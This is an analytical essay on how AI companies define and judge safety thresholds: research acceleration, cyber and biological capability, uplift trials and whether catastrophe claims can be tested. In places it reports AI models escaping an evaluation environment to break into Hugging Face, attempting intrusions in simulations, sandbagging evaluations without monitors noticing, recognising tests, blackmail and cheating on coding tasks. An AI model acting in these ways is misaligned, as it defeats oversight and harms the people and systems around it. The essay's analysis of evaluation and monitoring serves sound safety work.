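Anthropic could avoid some of these problems by running an experiment. It could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others the model from a year before. After two months, graders who don't know which model each team used would assess the results. Everyone would still have AI, so fewer people would refuse to take part. The experiment would measure only the benefit of a year's improvement in the models, and the company would lose time because some teams would work more slowly. But the result would be better evidence about AI's contribution than a survey, and Anthropic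 could say in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold.

### Is 1.9 a doubling?

Even someone who took METR's figures as exact could not be certain whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A pace 1.9 times the old one is a gain of 0.9. If AI caused 80 per cent of that gain, it contributed 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and other causes contributed 0.18. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and the other causes alone to about 1.2.

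This calculation is only an illustration. The 80 per cent is a guess about the current acceleration, while the 1.9 covers the whole period since October 2025. The causes can also interact, as when more computing power lets AI agents run more experiments, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. Still, the calculation shows how much the result depends on how the rule is read. The columns give four possible values for the overall pace, and a value of 2 or more means that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

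| What must be at least 2 | Pace 1.4 | Pace 1.9 | Pace 2.0 | Pace 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overall pace, compared with the old pace | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| The old pace plus AI's share of the gain, compared with the old pace | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| The overall pace, compared with today's pace without AI | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

If the overall pace of progress is 1.9 times the old one, it doesn't count as a doubling under any of the interpretations, and at exactly 2.0 times it counts only under the first. The last interpretation requires about 2.7 times the old pace. If the true pace is at the upper end of METR's interval, Anthropic has crossed the threshold under all of them.

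The policy's text supports more than one of these readings. Anthropic refers to the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI. Taken literally, that means today's pace without AI, as in the last row. But Anthropic requires only that automation be a substantial cause of the doubling, and it lists extra staff and computing power as other possible causes. If the comparison had already removed the effect of those other causes, there would be little reason to mention them. This favours the first row, as does Cotra's summary of the rule, which compares the new pace with the fastest earlier one.

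Her conclusion that Anthropic has crossed the threshold is therefore reasonable if "about twice" counts as a doubling. It is weaker if the estimate has to reach 2 or if Anthropic must first subtract the effect of other causes. The old pace is uncertain too. If AI was already helping with research in 2025, progress during METR's comparison period was faster than it would have been without AI, and the true acceleration is larger than 1.9. If Anthropic's models improved faster during some earlier run of three generations, the acceleration is smaller.

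The phrase "observe or expect" is also ambiguous. Suppose Anthropic measures a pace of 1.9 today and expects 2.3 by spring. The company has already crossed the threshold if "expect" covers the future pace, but not if it refers only to today's. The policy sets no date for the expectation. A company that tells investors it may "imminently" meet the threshold comes close to meeting it on the first reading, though "may" is weaker than "expect".

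Anthropic could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a worked example, as it did for the difference between 9-fold and 81-fold growth. It would need to give an index, a starting period, an estimate with its margin of error and the share attributed to each cause, then say whether those figures cross the threshold.

Another weakness, which a worked example wouldn't fix, is that the pace can change when the models do not. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, during METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. If Anthropic did so by cutting the computing power for experiments, and its pace fell from 2.1 to 1.3, it would drop below the threshold for acceleration with the same models. A thief who stole one of them could still use it to speed up research elsewhere.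 The separate condition about replacing all research staff doesn't have this problem, because it concerns what the models could do, but a model can greatly help researchers long before it can replace them.

### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also combines two kinds of evidence. A model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it either works as a superhuman research scientist (a leading indicator) or speeds up AI progress enough (a lagging indicator). To meet the second condition, progress equal to a new generation of models must take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace must last for several months. OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example of a generation and suggests that such a step might shrink to four weeks.

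| Part | Anthropic's rule on pace | OpenAI's rule on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Growth in overall AI capabilities | Time needed for a generation's worth of progress |
| Comparator | The pace expected without much help from AI, and the fastest earlier pace | The pace in 2024 |
| Cutoff | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
| Procedure | No named test | No named test, but one example |
| Date | No minimum period | Several months at the new pace |
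| Who decides | Anthropic | OpenAI |

OpenAI's rule is in some ways easier to check. It uses a fixed year for comparison, gives an example of the progress that counts, and sets a cutoff high enough that an error of 10 or 20 per cent would rarely matter. If three successive models each took twenty weeks and improved about as much as o3 did over o1, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI had not crossed the threshold. The rule also doesn't require OpenAI to estimate what would have happened without AI, although it refers to progress that the model causes.

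The drawback is that the warning comes very late. A company with METR's figure of 1.9 would be well short of the cutoff. In the simple model above, a fivefold overall pace would require training methods to improve nine times as fast, which would take 81 times as much research labour. Waiting for several months of evidence adds to the delay, because a company moving at five times the old pace makes fifteen months of ordinary progress in three months. OpenAI says that it will halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but by the time it has the evidence, its models could have advanced by more than a year of progress at the old pace.

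The leading indicator is meant to give an earlier warning, but it is much vaguer. In May 2026, a critic called the self-improvement threshold "hardly falsifiable". The criticism fits the "superhuman research scientist" well, because OpenAI doesn't specify whether a system must beat a typical scientist, the best one or a whole team, or on which tasks. In the TasteVal study, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best of 24 experts. OpenAI's wording would allow one person to call that a superhuman research scientist and another to object that scientists also decide which questions are worth asking.

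The criticism applies less well to the fivefold rule, because observations could clearly contradict it. Its weak point is the phrase "a generation's worth of progress". If OpenAI released small improvements every four weeks, it could argue that each was too small to be a generation, and a critic could argue that each was large enough. A fixed gain on an index such as Epoch AI's would define a generation more clearly than the names of two models do.

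### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind asked a similar question about its own work and got a different answer. In October 2026, it reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

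A company can get most of its code from AI and still progress at nearly the old pace, because writing code is only part of research. If coding takes up a fifth of researchers' time, even instant code would make their work only 1.25 times as fast, and the gain would be smaller if people had to check the code. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor substitute for measuring progress.

DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment in its organisation. Under Anthropic's rule, a rise with those causes would not count, however large it was. Both companies' findings could be right, since Anthropic may use AI more heavily in research, or its internal models may be better at research. But the companies used different indexes, and they may have chosen different starting dates or treated unreleased models differently.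 METR's estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, so a difference in method could account for much of the gap between the companies' findings.

DeepMind's account also changed within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have meant gains made after the October report, or used the term more loosely than the company's researchers had. Measuring the pace of progress and agreeing on how to divide the credit for it would help show which explanation is right.

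Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If Google DeepMind and OpenAI did the same, one team could apply the same index, starting date and method to all three. It could then find out whether Anthropic is accelerating while Google DeepMind is not, or whether their results differ only because they measured different things.

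## What does it mean when a company "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability?

Thresholds for AI research mostly concern what happens inside AI companies. Safety frameworks also have thresholds for misuse by outsiders, which a model crosses if it would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. A company can't wait for such an attack before it acts. It also can't prove that a model lacks the ability to help, because it can't test every way of using the model. Companies have therefore begun to add safeguards when they "cannot rule out" that ability.

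### What misuse thresholds describe

The Frontier Model Forum sorts thresholds into four types: compute, risk, capability and outcome-based. For biological weapons, a compute threshold might be 10^26 training operations. A risk threshold might be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses the model to kill more than a thousand people. Aviation regulators can set risk thresholds because they know how often aircraft have failed, but AI companies have no comparable records. Most use capability thresholds instead, such as whether a model could coach a beginner through making a known pathogen.

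Outcome-based thresholds concern catastrophes that haven't happened, so a company tests how much its model would contribute to a threat scenario rather than using effect measures. A threat scenario is a way someone could use a model to cause such a catastrophe.

One scenario in Meta's framework involves a small group with low or moderate skill that learns enough to complete complex laboratory work. According to a comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Meta will not release a model that gives significant help with a scenario, and will stop developing one that can "uniquely enable" a complete scenario. Meta withholds the details of its scenarios for security reasons, so outsiders can't check whether its tests match them.

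The word "uniquely" makes the result depend on what other companies have released. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that Meta counts only "net new" outcomes, which people could not achieve with existing tools, including rival models. If a rival released an equally capable model last week, Meta's model no longer enables anything new. Withholding it would then prevent little harm, which is a reason for the rule, but the Forum warns that the rule can lead to "risk creep". Suppose each new model raises a beginner's chance of success by 4 percentage points over the best existing tools, and the rule allows increases of up to 5. After ten models, the chance has risen by 40 points without any company crossing its threshold, although the second model would have crossed it if the baseline were fixed.

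The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological risks lists its members' thresholds as of May 2025. They are similar, but their baselines differ:

| Company | Who gets help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People without expertise | "Material uplift" | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with basic scientific training | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
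| Google DeepMind | People with few resources | "Significantly assist" | No baseline stated |
| OpenAI | People with basic relevant training | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools of 2021 |

The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" leave each developer to judge how much help is too much. Setting a number doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Elon Musk's company xAI set a limit under which its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That is easy to check, but it measures how often the model refuses to answer, not whether it is able to.

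### OpenAI's finding on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model can reach this level in two ways. One is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and exploit them with no human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. ("Hardened" means that the system has extra protection.)

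OpenAI responded to the finding immediately by tightening security around Astra, pausing internal work with it that did not meet the new requirements, and arranging for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. This may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of its cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

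Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay the threshold caused. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and it kept a large training run on hold until 28 August. But OpenAI did begin monitoring every use of Astra with tools as a direct result of the finding. It estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

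After 25 days, OpenAI decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

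Finding a software flaw that nobody knew about is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, because the model can't have memorised it and the software's makers can confirm that it is real. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, with limits on access to its cyber capabilities.

### How many systems are "many"?

It is less clear that the published evidence shows what the definition requires. The six-part check shows where the wording leaves room for disagreement:

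| Part | OpenAI's Critical threshold | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Ability to find and exploit unknown flaws | Whether one success is enough |
| Comparator | None | How experts would do with the same time and money |
| Cutoff | "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many, how well protected and which systems are critical |
| Procedure | "Without human intervention" | Who chooses the target and tools, and how much the model may spend |
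| Date | None | When a finding expires |
| Who decides | OpenAI | What happens if outside experts disagree |

OpenAI's public account of the expert tests describes one browser and one operating system. These could reasonably count as "many" systems because both may run on a great many computers, but one could also argue that they are only two, and that neither is critical in the way a power station or a bank is. OpenAI's summary is looser than its definition. It refers to "well-protected systems" without the word "critical", and its statement that no person guides "each step" would allow some human help.

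The vagueness did little harm here because OpenAI chose the stricter classification. A company that wanted to avoid new safeguards could have pointed to the same results and argued that two systems are not many, and nobody could have proved it wrong. To prevent this, OpenAI could give an outside evaluator a list of 20 fully updated systems, including some used by hospitals and electricity companies, and state in advance that a model reaches the threshold if it breaks into at least five within a week each, on a fixed budget. The evaluator could keep the list secret until the test.

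### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had acted on a similar finding more than a year earlier. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The threshold for these protections was a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it wrote that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", although it had been possible for every earlier model (quoted by the Longterm Wiki).

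Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes filters that block dangerous answers, along with more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, because stealing a model requires copying a very large file.

Anthropic called the decision proactive, but its policy also required the protections for any model it had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how a model that had reached the threshold differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The protections were the same in both cases, but Anthropic could remove or adjust them for Opus 4 if later tests showed that it was below the threshold.

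### Who has to prove what

Acting on "cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof. The company has to add safeguards unless it can show that the model is below the threshold. The stricter rule for the mock network works the same way.

Anthropic took on this burden in October 2024, in a policy revision that also removed the requirement to use tests specified in advance. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests might miss new risks. That is a fair point, but without the requirement, the company both chooses the evidence and judges whether it is good enough.

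Precaution can be justified even when a model is probably not dangerous. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent the harm from releasing a dangerous model, which would otherwise average $10 billion. The safeguards are then worth the money whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 per cent. A company that waited until the danger was more likely than not would wait far too long, and it would still need time to build the safeguards.

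But "cannot rule out" could describe a chance of 2 per cent or 90 per cent, which would justify very different amounts of effort and delay. Safeguards also burden users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including by people defending computer systems.

A "cannot rule out" finding can also be permanent. Suppose a company can rule out a capability only if its models score below 60 per cent on a set of biology questions. Once its models score 95 per cent, it will never be able to rule out the capability again, even if knowing the answers gives little help in a laboratory. Many current tests are question sets like this. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that automatically graded questions made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 per cent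 of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

A low score may not be conclusive either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing. If high scores can't rule out a capability and evaluators don't trust low ones, the company needs another kind of evidence. It should say in advance what that evidence would be, or temporary precautions will become permanent without anyone deciding that they should.

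### A new threshold for novel weapons

In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new version would "better track the threat model of concern".

| | April 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
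| Possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Comparison | None stated | Recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, in a world with only 2023's AI models |

The new version is easier to test because it has a comparator and a baseline year. It also covers less extreme disasters, but the model must do more to meet it. If a team already has a leading specialist and the model halves the time she needs, the model has helped significantly without substituting for her. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that the new wording leaves out every kind of help except substitution for scarce expertise.

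The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, in August, Anthropic said its models might give significant help to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. Under the April wording, the company might have found it hard to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold, though that version also required greater possible damage. Anthropic may have had good reasons for changing the threshold. It could show that it wasn't simply moving the threshold away from its models by reporting for a year how each model compares with both versions.

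Even the clearer threshold relies heavily on expert opinion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that this model probably did not cross it. But the review notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the main evaluations, and that only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. In one automated test, the model had a budget of about $50 in tokens, while human participants had two to three hours, valued at $150 to $250 an hour. A larger token budget might have raised the model's score. The review also found no sign that any outside organisation had checked the result.

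### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, before any disaster occurs. Researchers randomly give some participants a model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do at a harmless task that resembles part of an attack. Because assignment is random, the two groups should differ only by chance apart from their access to the model, which solves a problem that makes economic data hard to interpret.

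| Trial | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Average score of 63% with the model and 25% without |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) | Beginners solved biology problems on a computer, some for up to 13 hours | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) | 153 beginners did practical work in a laboratory | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without |

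Anthropic's trial shows how a company can be unable to rule out a dangerous capability. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* gives the result as a 2.53-fold improvement. In its system card for Opus 4, Anthropic said that the added risk would be acceptable with an improvement of up to 2.8-fold and significant at 5-fold. The result was below both figures, but each group's average had a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points. The improvement could therefore have been as small as 50 / 38 = 1.3-fold or as large as 76 / 12 = 6.3-fold. Both extremes are unlikely, but a trial this imprecise could not show that the model was safely below either figure.

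An earlier trial of Meta's Llama 3 found no significant improvement in the attack plans of people with low or moderate skill. That doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Llama 3 was an older and weaker model.

The two trials from 2026 measured different things, although their results seem to disagree more sharply. In one, AI helped beginners a great deal with problems on a screen. In the other, a laboratory trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, beginners also had to use their hands, notice mistakes and repeat failed steps. Such practical skill is often called tacit knowledge because it is hard to put into words. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that companies rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may feel safer than they should.

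The laboratory trial is some evidence that the barrier is real for beginners, but it doesn't show that AI gave no help. Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial this size would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

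Trials also differ from real attacks in time and motivation. Anthropic set its 2025 threshold assuming an attacker with funding and up to a year, far longer than any of these trials lasted. Models also improve quickly, so a trial of models from mid-2025 gives little reassurance about those released a year later. A company could repeat the same trial with each major model and commit to treating the threshold as crossed unless the upper end of the interval was below, say, a twofold improvement. This would need many more participants, but the company could then rule out the capability if the result was low enough, and would have a reason to act if it wasn't.

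### What real incidents can confirm

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was better evidence of ability than a test on any mock network, because the target was a real company. The models were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, and no attacker was directing them. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 agents joined the attack. The incident shows what a large group could do, but not whether one agent could have done it alone.

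The incident also does not show that the models met the Critical threshold, since a breach at one company does not amount to breaching "many" systems. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical. Models without that classification could therefore still cause a serious breach. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the main failure was testing the models without equally good safeguards.

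OpenAI later based a new test on the incident. In a simulation without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of attempts, and Astra never did. This suggests that Astra is less inclined to cheat, but it does not show whether Astra could carry out such an attack if told to. The result is also less reassuring if there were few attempts or if Astra recognised the test.

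The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used a model to search these exchanges, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations. All but 62 came from the company's teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

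This is good news, but it is weak evidence of what the models could do. If one person in 100,000 would seriously try to make a biological weapon, the expected number among 50,000 contractors is 0.5, so Anthropic would probably have found no attempt even if its models could have helped an attacker a great deal.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases show that the threat is real, but not whether the attempts would have succeeded. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the reported cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The models' safeguards may have deterred attackers, fewer attackers may have had access to them, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

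## When do claims about risk or readiness become unfalsifiable?

A claim about risk or readiness becomes unfalsifiable when its defenders can reconcile it with every possible result. For example, people can read Anthropic's record of disrupted misuse as proof that the safeguards work or as a sign that the company missed the worst cases. An unfalsifiable claim may still be true, but evidence can't settle the matter until its defenders say what would count against it.

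### Claims of danger, safety and readiness

Suppose a model behaves well in every test, and a critic replies that it is hiding its real aims. The critic would also have taken bad behavior as confirmation, so the tests cannot show whether the claim is true.

Critics may also warn that disaster is one model away, and repeat the warning after each model proves harmless. This can be reasonable, just as an engineer who warns that a bridge will collapse under a heavy enough lorry isn't proved wrong when a lighter one crosses safely. But the safe models should change the critics' estimates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance that one of the next ten generations of models will cause a disaster, spread evenly over the ten. After five safe generations, she should raise her probability that all ten will be safe from 50 to 67 per cent, although her probability that the next one will cause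 a disaster also rises, from 5 to 6.7 per cent. If she never gives any numbers, no run of safe models can count against her forecast.

Claims of safety can be just as hard to refute. People who think machines only simulate understanding can dismiss every new success as not real intelligence. Others cite the lack of an AI catastrophe so far, which is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 10 per cent a year since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the probability of four years without one would still have been 66 per cent. Applying the calculation for 60 failed attempts to those four years gives an upper bound of 53 per cent on the annual chance. Earlier models were also weaker, so those years are a poor guide to the next four.

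People can also use uncertainty to argue that AI is safe, but we can't know that the future will be safe if nobody can foresee it. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* quotes a writer who argues that nobody can foresee the futures AI might bring, and that people who discuss them at length become too pessimistic because destruction is so easy to describe. The writer may be right about the pessimism in many discussions.

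When a claim of readiness can't be tested, the usual reason is that it doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say how unlikely such harm has to be. Staff must choose a measure and a minimum standard for each safeguard, so a number may exist for a particular release. Unless that number is published, OpenAI could say after almost any failure that the risk had been sufficiently small.

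People can make all three kinds of claim testable by committing to a prediction:

| Claim | Hard to refute | Testable version | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | The model behaves well only because it is hiding its aims | When researchers suppress its internal signs of recognising a test, it will sabotage at least 50 of 1,000 tasks | Fewer than 50, with a method that has exposed models trained to hide sabotage |
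| Safety | The model only imitates intelligence, so it can't be dangerous | It will not take over any of 20 mock networks whose flaws became public after its training | One takeover |
| Readiness | The safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Monitors will raise an alert within 30 minutes in at least 95 of 100 staged break-ins | Six or more late or missing alerts |

The 30 minutes is OpenAI's own target for its new monitoring, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Each testable version is a weaker claim than the original. Monitors that catch staged break-ins could miss a real one, and a model that passes the sabotage test could be hiding its aims in some other way. But the test results should change how confident people are in the original claim.

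### The dispute over arguments for catastrophe

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will produce AI with preferences very different from people's. They expect such AI, once it is powerful enough, to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The founders of the AI company Mechanize reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this theory can't be tested (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025).

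Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about how training works should predict something about today's models, and that one that makes predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office, since the same reasoning could explain away any kindness.

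The comparison is effective against an unsupported suspicion, but Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence. They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts cases such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok making antisemitic remarks. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the cases fit human drives better. S.K., a forum user, responds line by line in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* and points to stranger behaviour, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals.

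Neither side had said in advance what would count as alien. People have done so many bad things that almost any misbehaviour by a model resembles one of them, while also being odd in some detail. The two sides could agree on a definition, then ask judges who don't know about the dispute to apply it to the next model's failures. If Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail as support for their theory, they would also have to count a series of more capable models that never blackmail anyone as evidence against it.

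The lack of plots is less informative than Barnett and colleagues suggest. S.K. notes that no known model could survive without people or take over, so an attempt would gain it nothing. Both theories therefore predict few plots from current models. The reply is reasonable, but it means a lack of plots can't count against Yudkowsky and Soares until models are strong enough for a plot to succeed.

The view from Mechanize has a similar gap, because progress with weaker models fits both this view and that of Yudkowsky and Soares. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many levels between powerless and unstoppable, which would give developers time to find and fix problems, as happened with cars and aeroplanes. They point out that models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But Yudkowsky also accepts that companies may be able to patch particular problems. He and Soares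 think the methods for controlling AI will fail when an AI first becomes able to defeat its makers, because nobody can test them under those conditions beforehand.

A better test would measure how well safety methods carry over to stronger models. Researchers could develop a method on one model, then apply it unchanged to models one, two and three generations newer. If sabotage in hidden tests became more common with each generation, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. If it stayed equally rare, that would support Barnett and colleagues. No such experiment could cover the final step to a model that can win, but the results could count against either side.

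### Testing the parts of an argument

The strongest defence of catastrophe arguments is that researchers can test parts of the argument for expecting a catastrophe, even if an event that can happen only once may be impossible to test in advance. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) takes no side on whether AI will cause extinction. It points out that nobody should test the claim directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Gathering even indirect evidence often requires building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if the risk is real.

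They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme, will result in the extinction of humanity". No existing system could refute this, because a defender could always say that it had not pursued its goal far enough. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how much pursuit is too much. But the argument for it depends on four premises, and current evidence bears on at least three of them:

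| Premise | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| People can't specify exactly what they want | Models follow the intended meaning of their goals in cases that nobody considered during training |
| An agent with a badly specified goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings | Agents with deliberately flawed goals don't take extra resources, even when they easily could |
| A powerful enough agent can get around any restrictions | More capable agents escape from the same closed environment no more often than weaker ones |
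| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Little that anyone could safely observe |

The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for the third premise, since the agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them. It doesn't show that they could have escaped a more secure one.

Evidence against one premise can make the whole argument much less probable. Suppose someone gives the four premises probabilities of 80, 70, 50 and 60 per cent, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The whole argument then has a probability of about 17 per cent. If experiments reduced the third figure from 50 to 10 per cent, the argument's probability would fall to about 3 per cent. For this reason, a commenter on *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* recommends a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that sets out the case as a series of separate premises.

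Kovarik and colleagues are less hopeful about settling the question with mathematics. A useful model of the argument has to include people made of simpler parts, surroundings that the agent can take apart, and some realistic way for the agent to get around its restrictions. Giving the agent two buttons marked "help" and "harm" isn't enough. A rigorous proof also requires working out the agent's best strategy, which experts can usually do only in simple models. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger even if it is real. A model that is too complex for proofs could still be useful for experiments.

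### When a model recognises the test

Tests of these premises assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, give reasons to doubt that assumption. They describe models that show signs of detecting when they are being tested, and OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing.

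Good test results are much weaker evidence of safety if a dangerous model can recognise tests. Suppose a safe model behaves well in 99 per cent of tests, and a dangerous model that can't recognise tests behaves well in 50 per cent. Ten independent good results then multiply the odds that a model is safe by about 900. Now suppose the dangerous model recognises nine tests out of ten, always behaves well in those, and behaves well in half of the rest. It will behave well in 95 per cent of all tests, and ten good results will multiply the odds of safety by only 1.5.

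Recognising a test isn't the same as cheating on it, since a model might notice the test and behave as it always does. A low score could also mean that the model lacks the ability. Evaluators can look for several kinds of evidence to tell concealment from inability:

- **Scores below chance.** On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers. A model that guesses has less than a one in eight million chance of getting five or fewer, so such a score suggests that it knows the answers and is avoiding them. A more careful model would aim for 25.
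- **Scores that depend on the consequences.** Evaluators could tell a model in half the runs that a high score will lead to its release, and in the other half that it will lead to retraining. A model that lacks the ability should do equally badly in both.
- **Fast improvement.** As with the stealth tests, a score that jumps after a little training suggests that the model already had the ability.
- **Behaviour in real work.** A model may use an ability in an ordinary job that it didn't show in the test.

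None of these methods is reliable alone. Someone who is convinced that a model is hiding something can say that it evaded every method, so evaluators also need to test the methods on models trained to conceal an ability, as a positive control. If the methods detect concealment in nearly all of these models and find none in the new one, concealment becomes less likely, though a more capable model might still hide an ability in a way that the trained ones did not.

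Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should either overcome a model's deliberate underperformance or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could do. That is the right approach, but the framework doesn't specify how to calculate the bound.

Evidence from real work also depends on someone collecting it. Constantin reports that OpenAI underestimated what the model that broke into Hugging Face could do, and so was not monitoring it. Because the company believed the model was not dangerous enough to watch, it lost one of the best ways to find out that this belief was wrong.

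### Changing a threshold after the result

A company can also protect a claim by changing the rule. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, eleven days after it reported its "cannot rule out" finding on Astra. According to Constantin, the company said most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

The timing looks bad, but OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It also later classified Astra as Critical, so it did not use the rewrite to avoid that result.

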